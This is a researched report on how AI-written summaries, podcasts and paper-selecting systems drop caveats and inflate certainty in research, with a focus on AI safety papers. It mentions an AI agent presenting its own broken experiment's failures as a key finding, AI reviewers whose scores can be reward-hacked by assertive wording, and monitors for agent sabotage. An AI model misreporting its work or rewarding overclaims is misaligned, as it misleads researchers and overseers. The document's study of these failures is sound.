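Belem and colleagues conclude that models generally tend to make findings sound more certain. The Claude and Gemini models did this, but GPT-5.4 made findings sound less certain about twice as often as more certain. Writing style may explain part of the difference. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite tended to write like journalists, with phrases such as "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the researchers' own "We find". The larger Claude model did considerably better than the smaller one, so models released since may do better still.

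The team also tested whole abstracts, which is closer to what a digest does. The test used 500 abstracts from the social and life sciences and included a summarising task meant to resemble a literature review. The five models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and made claims sound more certain 3 to 11 times as often as they made them sound less certain. Even GPT-5.4 nano, which had raised and lowered certainty almost equally often on single sentences, clearly raised it more often on abstracts.

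These figures are preliminary because Belem and colleagues haven't checked this version of their method against human judgements, and the method covers only claims that appear in both texts. It therefore doesn't count caveats that a summary leaves out altogether.

Repeated rewriting might distort findings further, since a finding can pass from an abstract to a feed and then to a digest. When the models paraphrased their own output several times, the certainty of scientific findings changed mainly in the first round, but that of radiology findings kept changing. Claude Haiku made 20% of the radiology findings sound more certain after one round and 40% after five. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many words expressing uncertainty as the scientific ones, which may have given the models more to remove each time.

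### Which instructions help

Belem and colleagues also added instructions one at a time, telling the models first to keep the meaning the same, then not to add unsupported content, and finally to preserve the original level of certainty. With all three, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites.

The third instruction, which specifically addressed certainty, did the most to remove the bias. The share of paraphrases that sounded more certain than the original fell from 26.7% to 25.8% with the first instruction, 24.6% with the second and 19.4% with the third. With the third, the models made findings sound more certain about as often as they made them sound less certain. They still changed the certainty of roughly 40% of findings, so the instructions mostly balanced the errors rather than preventing them.

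Unlike in the earlier study, a general request to avoid unsupported content didn't backfire. The two results don't contradict each other, because the later study used newer models and a different measure. Together they suggest that specifying what a summary must preserve works better than asking for accuracy in general. Neither team tested the most obvious instruction for a digest of safety papers, which is to state which models the researchers tested and how artificial the setting was.

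The findings conflict on whether to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized summary were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and recommended the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by making findings sound more certain. Until somebody tests both kinds of error on the same models and texts, lowering the temperature isn't a dependable fix.

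### What the abstract has already lost

An accurate summary of an abstract can still mislead, because the abstract may sound more confident than the paper. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS 120B the full text of 14,149 articles from eight journals. The model identified each article's main result and rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly it was claimed in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions.

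In six of the eight journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion. In the other two, which cover the humanities and social sciences, the three sections had similar scores. This counts against Grawitch's view that the abstract is the most guarded part of a paper, although researchers may speculate more widely in a discussion while stating their main result more carefully.

The model rated all three sections in a single answer, so what it had learned about how abstracts usually sound may have influenced the scores. Thelwall didn't compare the scores with human ratings because the question was how a language model would read the text. The model also didn't write any summaries, so the study makes overconfident summaries plausible but doesn't measure how often they occur.

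Thelwall was mainly concerned about papers that AI systems can't read in full because of copyright or paywalls. That is less of a problem in AI safety, where many papers are free on arXiv. A summariser could read these papers in full, but some services give it only the abstract.

Abstracts in machine learning have also become less cautious. For *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) collected 44,946 papers from 2020 to 2025 from NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and the language-processing conference EMNLP. They counted how often the abstracts used ten hedging words, including "may", "could", "suggest" and "likely". The rate fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 per 1,000 words before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 1.45 afterwards. The rate of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25 per 1,000 words. Hedging fell by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR, so a different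 mix of conferences doesn't fully explain the change.

The fall is large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. The average abstract has 177 words, so there was about one hedging word for every three abstracts before ChatGPT and one for every four afterwards. Even before ChatGPT, at least two-thirds of abstracts had none. Many caveats, such as "in models with 6.9 billion parameters", limit a claim without using any of these words.

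Jang and colleagues think that AI writing tools are removing signs of caution. As evidence, they cite stock phrases that suddenly became popular, such as "existing methods often", which appeared in 10 abstracts before ChatGPT and 174 afterwards. They also argue that assertive words would have become more common if researchers had simply become more confident.

AI tools probably don't explain the whole decline in hedging, though. A study that Thelwall cites found that hedging in the journal *Science* was already declining between 1997 and 2021. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that AI had substantially modified 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If hedging stayed the same in the other abstracts, the modified ones would have had to lose practically every hedging word to produce a fall of 22.8%. The share of AI-modified abstracts may be higher at these conferences, but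 changes in topics or in researchers' own habits probably also contributed.

Readers have to check a paper's abstract before they can blame the summariser for an overconfident summary. If researchers write "our method prevents deception" in the abstract, but write in the discussion that it may do so in small models, a summary that repeats the abstract repeats their overstatement.

### One-sentence summaries

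Very short summaries leave the least room for caveats. Many conferences ask researchers for a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") summary of their paper. In Jang and colleagues' collection, these average 20 words, and full papers about 12,000. The team had several models write an abstract and a TL;DR for each paper, then used a classifier to check whether the abstract supported the TL;DR. The classifier found support in 89% to 95% of cases and a contradiction in at most 0.4%.

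This is good evidence that models rarely contradict themselves when they shorten a text, but the test doesn't check what they leave out. In the earlier example of a monitor for AI agents, a TL;DR that omitted the drop from 92% to 60% would still pass.

In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) compared short descriptions of papers written by models and by human experts. They collected 35,626 descriptions that researchers had written of other people's papers, mostly in biology and medicine, for annotated reference lists. They gave five open models the abstracts of those papers and a target length, and asked for similar descriptions.

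The researchers' summaries averaged 25 words. Gemma 3's averaged 29, but the other models' averaged between 43 and 153, partly because they occasionally produced far longer outputs than they should have. The models' summaries were also harder to read. By a common readability measure, they required between 18 and 24 years of schooling, compared with about 15 for the researchers' summaries and 16 for the original abstracts.

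The models also stayed closer to the wording of the abstracts. About 46% of the words in the researchers' summaries didn't appear in the abstract, compared with 33% to 40% for the models. Lyu and Ke note that the researchers may have read the full papers, while the models saw only the abstracts. Staying close to an abstract reduces the risk of distorting it, but leaves out important caveats that appear only elsewhere in the paper, such as "but only in small models". A researcher who had read the paper could add these, but the study didn't record whether any did, so it doesn't show which kind of summary keeps more caveats.

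Hugging Face's paper pages have a similar one-sentence, AI-generated summary above the abstract. Hugging Face (2025) announced the feature for Daily Papers in its *Changelog* on May 22, 2025, saying that it summarizes the abstract and should make papers easier to scan and sort. If people use the summary to decide what to open or upvote, omitting caveats can also affect which papers do well in the feed.

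### One safety paper and its caveats

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained small models on documents about well-behaved AIs. The paper is an example of how few caveats such a line includes. The table lists ten of the paper's caveats and where they appear.

| Caveat | Where it appears | In the abstract? |
|---|---|---|
| The models have 6.9 billion parameters. | Abstract, methods, limitations | Yes |
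| Post-training weakens the effects. | Abstract, results | Yes |
| The harm from documents about misbehaving AIs did not carry over to a second set of questions. | Results | No |
| After post-training, the model trained on those documents did better than the ordinary one. | Results | No |
| Adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. | Section on capabilities | No |
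| Each test was a simplified scenario with two possible answers, and measured what a model chose, not what it could carry out. | Methods, limitations | No |
| The team could not afford to repeat the training runs to see how much results vary by chance. | Section on capabilities, limitations | No |
| Post-training left out several methods that leading AI companies use. | Limitations | No |
| The method did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model misbehave more broadly. | Discussion, future work, appendix | No |
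| Practitioners should not conclude that the method is enough to make a system safe. | Impact statement, after the conclusion | No |

A summary made from the abstract alone could therefore keep two of the ten. Hugging Face's AI-generated line for the paper by Tice and colleagues keeps neither. In that line, text about AI influences how models behave, with "aligned content reducing misalignment scores significantly". The word "significantly" isn't in the abstract. It replaces the actual figures, 45% and 9%, and some researchers will read it as a claim about statistical significance.

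The line has 24 words, which is enough room for the omitted details. This sentence includes them in 20: "In 6.9-billion-parameter models, documents about well-behaved AIs cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, though later training weakened the effect."

That sentence would still leave out the warning to practitioners, which is easy to overlook even in the paper because it comes at the end of the impact statement, just before the references. Tice and colleagues write there that their findings are not "evidence that alignment pretraining alone produces robustly safe systems". This may be the paper's most important caveat for someone deciding how to train a model. According to the limitations section, the small models in the study could not handle more realistic tests involving long tasks or tool use, which is why the warning is needed.

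The abstract also makes a claim broader than the main results support, which no summariser could correct without reading further. After describing both the harm from documents about misbehaving AIs and the benefit from documents about well-behaved ones, it says that "these effects" persist through post-training. The benefit did persist, but in the main experiment the harm didn't. Tice and colleagues did find lasting harm when they added documents about misbehaving AIs in other ways, so the claim has some basis. Visitors to the paper's ICML 2026 poster page see the same abstract.

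People drop caveats too, including people who know them well. When Tice and colleagues announced the work on the Alignment Forum in December 2025, their TL;DR left out the size of the models and the fact that post-training weakened the effects. They wrote that the effects persist and recommended that AI companies train for alignment from the start.

The researchers' advice later became more cautious. The abstract on the paper's Hugging Face page recommends that practitioners "pretrain for alignment as well as capabilities", whereas the February 2026 version of the paper recommends that they "consider" it. The researchers wrote both versions, though someone comparing them might blame an AI summary for the stronger wording.

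Gasteiger's digest, described earlier, covered at least five of the ten caveats. It discussed the paper in several paragraphs instead of one sentence, and its editor had read beyond the abstract.

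## Synthetic audio summaries, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 Google added Audio Overviews to NotebookLM, a tool for asking a language model about uploaded documents. Wang announced in *NotebookLM now lets you listen to a conversation about your sources* (2024) that the feature turns a document into a discussion with one click. Two synthetic voices talk through the material in the style of podcast hosts. A ten-minute recording has far more room for caveats than a one-sentence summary, although banter takes up some of the time.

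### From paper to conversation

Google hasn't published the full process, but Steven Johnson, who works on NotebookLM, outlined it in an interview that Willison quotes in *NotebookLM’s automatically generated podcasts are surprisingly effective* (2024). The system drafts and revises an outline of the episode, then writes a detailed script, critiques it and revises it. The last step adds the pauses, "likes" and banter of ordinary speech, which Johnson calls "disfluencies". He says people can't bear to listen to two robots talking to each other without them. Latent Space, a podcast that interviewed members of the team, gives a slightly different account, in which interjections such as "Oh really?" come from the speech model, not the script.

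Willison suspects that the voices come from SoundStorm, a Google research system, though the team didn't confirm this to Latent Space. SoundStorm takes a script that marks who speaks when, together with a short sample of each voice, and can generate 30 seconds of dialogue in half a second.

In heise online's *Google's Audio Overviews*, product lead Raiza Martin explained that the team chose a chatty style, with banter, storytelling, and questions and answers, and wanted the material to be "as interesting and accessible as possible". In its help page *Generate Audio Overview in NotebookLM*, Google also promises that the overviews reflect the sources objectively. It is hard to meet both aims when a paper is dry and its result is modest.

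The format probably encourages the same kinds of additions whatever the paper is about. If one host plays the newcomer, the other has to explain things, and an analogy is the quickest way. The hosts also have to react to each other, which favours surprise and excitement. Ending on the last result would sound abrupt, so they go on to discuss what the results might mean.

In *AI-generated podcasts*, Rettberg (2026) shows that some of what the hosts say depends little on the source. She made 20 episodes from a PDF of a single blank page. The hosts didn't recognise that the document was empty, and talked about puzzles, conspiracies and art. When she uploaded papers for a faculty board meeting at a publicly funded Norwegian university, they added American-style budgets that depend on tuition fees, and background on a "crisis in the humanities". Rettberg found that the hosts sounded excited about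 any topic and almost always ended by asking what the listener thought. Their excitement about a safety paper therefore doesn't show whether the paper is important.

### What people who knew the papers heard

Ian Flynn and Sean Peters, who study volcanoes on Mars, made overviews of three papers on that subject: a five-page letter, a 29-page research paper and a 23-page review. According to Pittwire's *AI-generated ‘podcasts’ are useful but prone to errors, says this Pitt researcher*, all three contained errors, always at the end. The letter identified a volcanic feature called a spatter cone, and the hosts went on to discuss liquid water and the possibility of life on Mars, which were not among the paper's conclusions. Other errors would have been harder for a non-expert to notice.

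Flynn and Peters found the analogies creative and fairly accurate. Three papers are too few to establish where errors usually fall, but one would expect them near the end if the hosts have run out of findings and moved on to implications. If a safety paper reported that a method reduced deception in two small models, the hosts could similarly end by discussing AI that never lies.

Philip Moons, editor-in-chief of the *European Journal of Cardiovascular Nursing*, and his colleagues generated podcast episodes about ten of the journal's papers and asked each paper's author to judge the episode, without revealing that AI had made it. Five of the papers reported original research, and the others included reviews and a patient's perspective. The authors filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview three days later, according to Optics and Photonics News' *AI-Generated Podcasts for Science Communication*.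 The team used eight episodes unchanged but regenerated two with extra instructions, so the results are slightly more favorable than they would be for a user's first attempts.

Most of the ten authors considered the AI-generated podcast episodes reliable, according to the European Society of Cardiology (2025). They also reported inaccuracies, missing context and hype, including the words "amazing" and "groundbreaking". One episode confused managing heart failure with diagnosing it. Five authors said they would be surprised to learn that AI had made the podcast. All ten thought the episodes would suit patients and the general public best, though some thought they could also help health workers keep up with research.

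Authors are good at spotting wrong statements about their own work, but they may be worse at noticing a missing caveat, because they already know it and can fill it in as they listen.

Shoulders, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Literature Evaluation Pedagogy Through AI-Generated Podcasts*, asked directly about omissions. Pharmacy students presented a clinical trial in class and got feedback from a facilitator, then heard a short NotebookLM episode about the same trial and wrote down what they thought of it. Of 230 students, 73% called the episode accurate and only 4% inaccurate. But 77% of those who commented on omissions thought it had left out important information, and 32% of those who addressed whether it was misleading thought it was.

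The students were beginners, and asking people about omissions encourages them to find some. The teachers had also chosen the short format and given NotebookLM no instructions about what to include. Still, the gap between the two answers is large, and it is consistent with the tests of written summaries.

The share of students who found the episode misleading also varied across the three trials. It was 20% for a trial of a food supplement and 48% for a trial that tested whether painkillers were not unacceptably worse than antibiotics for urinary infections. Shoulders and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory. A finding of "not much worse" may be harder to turn into lively conversation than a finding that something works, which would matter for safety papers with negative results.

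AI-generated podcasts can also add material that benefits whoever makes them. WisBlawg's *Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts of Scholarly Works* (2025) describes an episode that the paper-sharing site Academia.edu generated from an article by the post's author. The article recommended sharing work on social media, and the episode added a suggestion to share it on Academia.edu. The recording never mentioned AI and introduced its host as the company's chief executive.

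### Scoring a script turn by turn

Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026), in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, ran a much larger test. They collected 1,500 documents of 2 to 50 pages, 300 each from academic, legal, policy, financial and medical sources. The academic ones came from arXiv. Five language models wrote podcast scripts in which a host asks questions and an expert answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then compared every turn with the document and gave it a score from 1 (not supported at all) to 5 (fully supported). A script's faithfulness is the average:

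fᵢ = (1 / mᵢ) × Σⱼ F(tᵢⱼ, dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the document, tᵢⱼ is turn j of its script, mᵢ is the number of turns, and F is the score GPT-4o gives a turn.

GPT-4o's own scripts did best, with an average of 3.89. Across the models, average scores were lowest for academic papers (3.38) and highest for policy documents (4.05).

Very different scripts can have the same average score. A ten-turn script averages 3.8 if seven turns score 5 and three score 1, and also if eight score 4 and two score 3. The first script has three unsupported turns, while the second has only small additions throughout.

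A low score doesn't always mean that something is false, either. Dutta and colleagues give the example of a NotebookLM script that mentioned ChatGPT as part of the legacy of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the type of network behind today's language models. That is true, but the paper can't support it because ChatGPT didn't exist in 2017. Unsupported questions and examples are also penalised, so a helpful analogy of the kind that Flynn and Peters praised could lower a script's score. The problem for researchers is that the audio doesn't distinguish the paper's findings from what the model added from its training data.

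Ten students scored 328 turns to check GPT-4o's judging. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with theirs, well above the 0.43 of the best older automatic measure. GPT-4o also graded its own scripts, and models may favour their own writing. But Qwen2.5-72B also rated GPT-4o's scripts above its own when the team used it as the judge, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking. A bigger limitation is that all five models date from 2024, and current ones may do considerably better. The team scored text rather than audio, so the study doesn't cover mispronunciations or an excited tone of voice.

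Their remedy, "catch-n-repair", works while the model is writing the script. A smaller model checks each new turn against the document. If it flags a turn as unfaithful, the writing model rewrites that turn using only facts stated in the document before continuing. This keeps an invented detail from becoming the subject of the next question.

The team trained the checker on about 17,600 faithful turns and 9,400 unfaithful ones from a model they had told to stray from its sources. The checker remained unreliable, with an F1 of 67% for detecting unfaithful turns. Even so, the method improved GPT-4o's scripts in a test on 40 documents, half from the original five fields and half from other areas, such as business practices.

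| Documents | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five fields | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Other areas | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The average gain in faithfulness was 0.30 points, or 0.45 with Qwen as the judge. Coverage, which the judge also scored from 1 to 5, fell slightly. That makes sense, because rewriting a turn removes unsupported claims but doesn't prompt the model to add anything it missed.

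### A faithful script without the caveats

Suppose an audio summary covers the monitor for coding agents from the earlier example. The host asks what the team built, and the expert describes the monitor. The host asks how well it worked, and the expert says, "In simulated projects, it caught 92% of the planted sabotage." The host then asks whether companies could use it, and the expert replies that the team thinks it may help in practice.

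The paper supports every turn, so this script could score a perfect 5. The script keeps the word "may" and says that the projects were simulated. But it omits the drop to 60%, the false alarms and the small size of the models tested. Catch-n-repair would not change the script, because no turn is unfaithful.

Only a measure of coverage can reveal this loss. In the test by Dutta and colleagues, Llama 3.3 was about as faithful as Qwen2.5-72B but scored 2.75 for coverage, compared with 4.37 for Qwen and 4.81 for GPT-4o. Even a high coverage score doesn't rule out the loss, because the judge rated how well a script covered the document's "major points". A judge that doesn't count the 60% as a major point would give the monitor script a high score too. The students who checked the judge scored faithfulness but didn't score coverage.

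A stricter test would first list a paper's caveats, such as the ten in *Alignment Pretraining*, and then check which ones the episode mentions. Users can also tell NotebookLM what to focus on, and Google lists a "Critique" format in which the hosts evaluate the material. Shoulders and colleagues suggest using the prompt to specify what an episode should include, but they haven't tried it.

### Why people listen anyway

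Some people who listen to an audio summary would otherwise not read the paper at all. In *PaperWave*, Yahagi, Chujo and colleagues (2025) built a tool that turns papers into interviews between a host and a synthetic "author". Eleven people, including five of the researchers themselves, used it for about two months in the summer of 2024 and kept diaries. They listened on trains and while walking the dog, mowing the lawn, doing housework or looking after children.

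The participants' first languages were Japanese and Korean, and hearing an English paper in their own language made it easier to start on it. One participant said that it lowered the hurdle to deciding whether to engage with a paper. This helps with selection because a person can try more papers, but the audio version may also determine which ones they go on to read.

Some participants struggled to pay attention. One couldn't follow an episode while doing anything else, another drifted back to work halfway through, and a third sometimes fell asleep. Listeners who stop paying attention early would miss any late caveats, though they might also miss some errors if those cluster at the end, as in the Mars overviews.

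Yahagi and colleagues studied where and why people listen to synthetic audio summaries, but didn't score the episodes for accuracy. All the participants came from the researchers' own two labs, and the first author was looking for other ways to read papers after taking a year off partly because of stress from literature reviews. The researchers disclose this as a possible bias, and they recommend the tool only as a supplement to reading.

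Doctors report similar advantages. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence–Driven Audio Learning Materials for Clinician-Educators* (Yasuhara, Kasai and colleagues, 2026), six physicians rated Japanese NotebookLM episodes based on two papers about teaching. The three who taught alongside their clinical work gave both episodes the highest rating for usefulness. The three specialists in medical education rated them slightly lower and warned that listeners who knew the field might find the content oversimplified. Safety researchers are in the specialists' position when they follow their own subfield and in the busy clinicians' position for everything else.

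No published account seems to describe a safety researcher using two-voice summaries to keep up with papers. Daily Paper Cast has covered a safety-related paper, about manipulating AI reviewers, but there are no figures on who listens to audio summaries of such papers.

### Narrated forum posts

Safety researchers' use of audio is better documented for narration, in which a synthetic voice reads a post word for word, than for summaries. peterhartree's daily routine included podcast feeds of forum posts, and a commenter on *Announcing the LessWrong Curated Podcast* expected to get through many more curated posts with audio.

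Narration avoids most of the problems with generated conversations because no model rewrites the text, but it still loses some content. In May 2026, LessWrong's curated feed carried a narration of "Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think", a post by the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute. The team argues that handing alignment research over to AI agents could produce badly misleading safety assessments, even if the agents aren't sabotaging the work. The narration left out the post's four footnotes, two of which were attached to important steps in the argument: confirming that the agents aren't scheming, and what a safety assessment has to show. The argument also refers to a figure, which listeners can't see. The post was already a summary of a longer paper, so the team had left out some material before it was narrated.

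Human narrators can convey images better than synthetic voices. When LessWrong replaced its human narrator with a synthetic voice, one listener complained, pointing out that the human had made the effort to describe images.

Podcast feeds of narrated posts are also selective. In 2023, *Announcement* introduced AI narration of every new LessWrong post on the site, initially for a few weeks. One podcast feed carried only curated posts and those with more than 125 karma, and the other carried only posts with more than 30. A post that stopped at 29 would have had a narration on its own page but would not have appeared in either feed, so a few early votes could decide whether people who mainly listen came across it.

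LessWrong's 30-karma feed includes criticism. For example, it narrated a post arguing that a much-anticipated interpretability paper from Anthropic had fallen short of expectations. Other feeds don't select posts by karma. *Narration podcasts for newsletters by Redwood, Epoch, Zvi* lists one with everything from the newsletter of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from powerful AI, and another with all of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletters. Subscribers to these feeds hear unpopular posts as well as popular ones, but only from writers they have already chosen to follow.

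## AI systems as readers and selectors of papers, 2025 to 2026

In the examples so far, people had usually picked the paper, directly or by voting, before a language model summarised it. Automated digests that start from Hugging Face's upvotes still work this way. Some researchers now describe a problem to a model and let it select which of several thousand papers are worth opening.

An AI system's mistakes in selecting papers are harder to notice than its mistakes in summarising them. A reader who doubts a summary can check it against the paper, but won't notice that the system left out a paper they have never heard of.

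A person picks a paper and then asks for a summary, whereas a model choosing among thousands of papers usually needs short versions of them first. If 4,000 papers are about 12,000 words each, they come to 48 million words, far too many for a model to read at once, but 100-word versions come to 400,000, which is manageable. The model then bases its choice on the short versions, so a caveat they omit can't affect which papers it picks.

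### A safety database that Claude built

The LessWrong database of close to 4,000 safety papers, mentioned earlier, was built so that a model working on a specific problem could go through all the entries and decide which papers to read. Its creator was new to AI safety and had found no good way to search for papers by technique or dataset. Claude summarised and tagged each paper. The creator has used the database to find datasets for another project.

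| Step | Papers | What is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Claude for as many safety papers as it can find, and add existing lists | About 350 | Work unknown to both Claude and the people who made the lists |
| Collect every paper that cites at least three of those | About 8,000 | Papers that cite other literature, and most work that isn't on arXiv |
| Have Claude read the ones it confidently considers safety papers | About 3,000 | Borderline papers, and any that Claude misjudged |

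The second step selects papers by what they cite, so a paper published yesterday can get in, which it couldn't in a ranking by citation count. But a paper on the same problem from another tradition, citing that tradition's literature, stays out. Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. They didn't measure reference lists, which may divide similarly. The step also favours recent work, because a paper from 2020 can't cite one from 2023. The creator suspects that coverage of 2020 and 2021 has the most gaps.

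Forum posts are the database's largest known omission. The first search found a couple, which the creator considered clearly too few. Several LessWrong readers asked for more. The database also had nothing from Distill, an online journal that published influential interpretability research, and lacked two papers from Transformer Circuits, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes. The creator has started work on adding forum posts, and anyone can submit a missing paper.

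In the third step, Claude rejected roughly 5,000 papers. Nobody has reported how many of them a safety researcher would have kept. If a researcher would have kept only one in 20, the database is missing about 250 relevant papers from this step alone. Reading the abstracts of 200 rejected papers chosen at random would give a reasonable estimate.

Claude also scored the papers for novelty, applicability and the computing power they require, but the creator advises against relying heavily on the scores. One reader thought Claude would need a warning that making today's models behave is a different problem from aligning a superintelligence. A database that treated the two problems as the same could return many papers about today's models to someone working on superintelligence.

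### Which papers a model thinks of first

The database began partly with papers that Claude suggested, so it matters what kind of papers models tend to suggest. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, 2025) tested this on 166 machine-learning papers from four leading conferences. They gave the models each paper's abstract, introduction, authors and conference, but hid which works the introduction cited. The models had to suggest a work for each of the 3,066 hidden references without searching the web.

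About 64% of GPT-4's suggestions were real papers, and about 17% were papers the researchers had cited. The median citation count of the real papers it suggested was 1,326 higher than that of the papers the researchers chose. This gap remained after the team controlled for publication year, title length, number of authors, and conference or journal. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also suggested more highly cited papers than the researchers chose.

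Most of the real papers GPT-4 suggested were linked by citation to the researchers' own references or to its other suggestions. It seems to have identified the topic and then named the best-known work on it, rather than listing famous papers at random.

Part of the gap comes from which titles a model can remember exactly. GPT-4 was more likely to get a title right if thousands of other papers had cited it, and only real papers have citation counts. But when Algaba and colleagues told GPT-4 which of its suggestions didn't exist and asked for replacements, more than 85% of the final suggestions were real, and the new ones had nearly the same characteristics as the old.

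A safety researcher who asks a model without search tools to recommend reading is therefore likely to get the field's standard references. These are useful to a newcomer but less so to someone who needs to know whether a method has since failed, because the paper reporting the failure may have few citations or be newer than the model's training data.

### Letting the model search

Models that search before they answer do much better. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such system, which searches 45 million scientific papers and revises its own drafts. *Nature* published the study in February 2026. Experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine compared the system's literature reviews with ones by PhD students and postdocs. They preferred one version of OpenScholar to the human reviews 51% of the time and another 70% of the time, according to Times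 Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026). They preferred ChatGPT's reviews only 31% of the time.

The researchers attribute OpenScholar's advantage mainly to the breadth and depth of its answers. Its answers were also longer, averaging 706 and 1,447 words for the two versions, compared with 424 for the human reviews. Some of the advantage might disappear if the human reviews were of similar length.

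The improvement in references is easier to interpret. When other models had to cite recent literature, they invented at least 78% of the titles they gave. The researchers found no invented references in OpenScholar's reviews on computer science or biomedicine. Each review cost one to five cents, so a researcher could afford one for every new project.

This is good evidence that a model can find and combine relevant papers about as well as a junior researcher, at least in experts' judgment. It doesn't show whether search removes the preference for famous papers, and a search engine that ranks by citations would restore that preference. Algaba and colleagues suspected that searching external databases might not greatly change which papers get attention, but they didn't test this. Experts comparing two reviews may also not notice that both left out the same obscure paper.

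Asai and colleagues emphasise that systems like OpenScholar can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

### How wording changes an AI reviewer's score

A model that picks papers has to judge them from text their authors wrote, and authors can describe the same result boldly or cautiously. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this choice of wording matters when AI models act as peer reviewers.

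The researchers took 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human review scores, and removed the authors' names. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then rewrote each paper, changing one feature of the writing at a time in a "positive" or "negative" direction. The models were instructed not to change the methods, the reported numbers or the substance of the findings. Some further rewrites combined all the positive changes. In total, there were 4,080 rewritten versions, or 4,200 manuscripts including the originals.

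Five models reviewed the manuscripts and gave each an overall score of up to 10. The table shows the average change from the original paper's score.

| Feature | Positive version | Change | Negative version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Stresses the comparisons that the paper reports | +0.29 | Plays down the method's advantage | −0.30 |
| Novelty | States claims assertively | +0.19 | States claims cautiously | −0.35 |
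| Scope | Frames the work broadly | +0.14 | Ties the work to the settings tested | −0.29 |
| Contributions | Lists them prominently | +0.19 | Works them into the text | +0.05 |
| Technical language | More formal | +0.14 | Plainer | +0.03 |
| Vocabulary and sentences | More sophisticated | +0.02 | Simpler | +0.01 |

Evidence and novelty made the most difference, and fancier vocabulary hardly mattered. The share of reviews with an acceptable score (at least 6) was 13 percentage points higher for the positive evidence versions than for the negative ones. The difference was 12 points for novelty and 9 for scope.

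*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* used stricter instructions for half of its reviews, requiring concrete evidence for high scores and telling the models not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. Scores fell by an average of 1.36 points, but the models didn't become less sensitive to wording overall. The gap between the two evidence versions grew from 0.46 to 0.72, although the effect of strictness varied across reviewers. The one-sentence summary on the paper's Hugging Face page nevertheless lists "evaluation strictness" among the things that shape the effects, so a model choosing papers from such summaries would get the wrong idea of this one.

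### What this means for cautious papers

The scope result is the most worrying for safety research, because many caveats tie a finding to the settings tested. In the earlier example of a monitor for coding agents, a careful team would write that it caught 92% of planted sabotage "in simulated projects, with two small models". Wording of this kind lowered papers' scores by 0.29 points on average, while broader framing raised them by 0.14. Li and colleagues warn that AI reviewers may penalise appropriately cautious writing. If safety researchers come to believe that AI systems determine who reads their work, they will have a reason to cut caveats from the papers themselves.

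But the experiment doesn't show that careful papers are generally at a disadvantage. The negative versions were more cautious than the authors had chosen to be, and some may have been too cautious. Playing down a real advantage also gives readers less information, so a lower score isn't always a mistake. The automatic checks covered features such as citations, equations and code, but couldn't guarantee that every sentence kept its meaning.

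The comparison also included no human reviewers. Confident writing may influence people's choices at least as much as a model's, in which case letting a model select papers would do no extra harm.

Claude Sonnet 5 tended to give rewritten papers lower scores whichever way they leaned, while GPT-5.5's scores moved relatively little. After any rewrite, a model's low scores tended to rise and its high scores tended to fall. Some of this movement is probably chance, since each model reviewed most manuscripts only once under each set of instructions, and an unusually high or low score is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one.

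Peer review also differs from picking papers for a digest. A change of 0.3 points could change the outcome for a paper near the cutoff, but not for one far above or below it. A direct test would give a model two versions of a safety paper, one with its caveats and one without, among a few hundred other papers, and count how often it picks each version.

Some of the study's planned reviews failed, apparently in some cases because the paper's topic triggered the models' safeguards. This may affect safety papers more than most, since research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) or on dangerous capabilities seems especially likely to trigger them. An automated digest could drop such a paper even though nobody had decided it was unimportant.

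### Telling a finding from a fault

Choosing papers well also requires recognising which result in a paper matters and whether it is real. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested related skills in October 2026 by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, including writing short research reports. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got about as much background as a new employee and one attempt per task. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and fell short when they had to interpret results.

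*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one failure that could easily happen in a safety evaluation. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A model that makes this mistake in its own experiment might also overlook it in someone else's, and recommend a paper whose alarming result comes from a broken test.

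In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Epoch's tasks are few, and they involve producing research. Choosing among finished papers may be easier. Models can also be useful when they perform well below an employee's standard. A researcher who would otherwise read 20 abstracts might do better with a model's shortlist from 4,000 papers, even if it misses some good ones.

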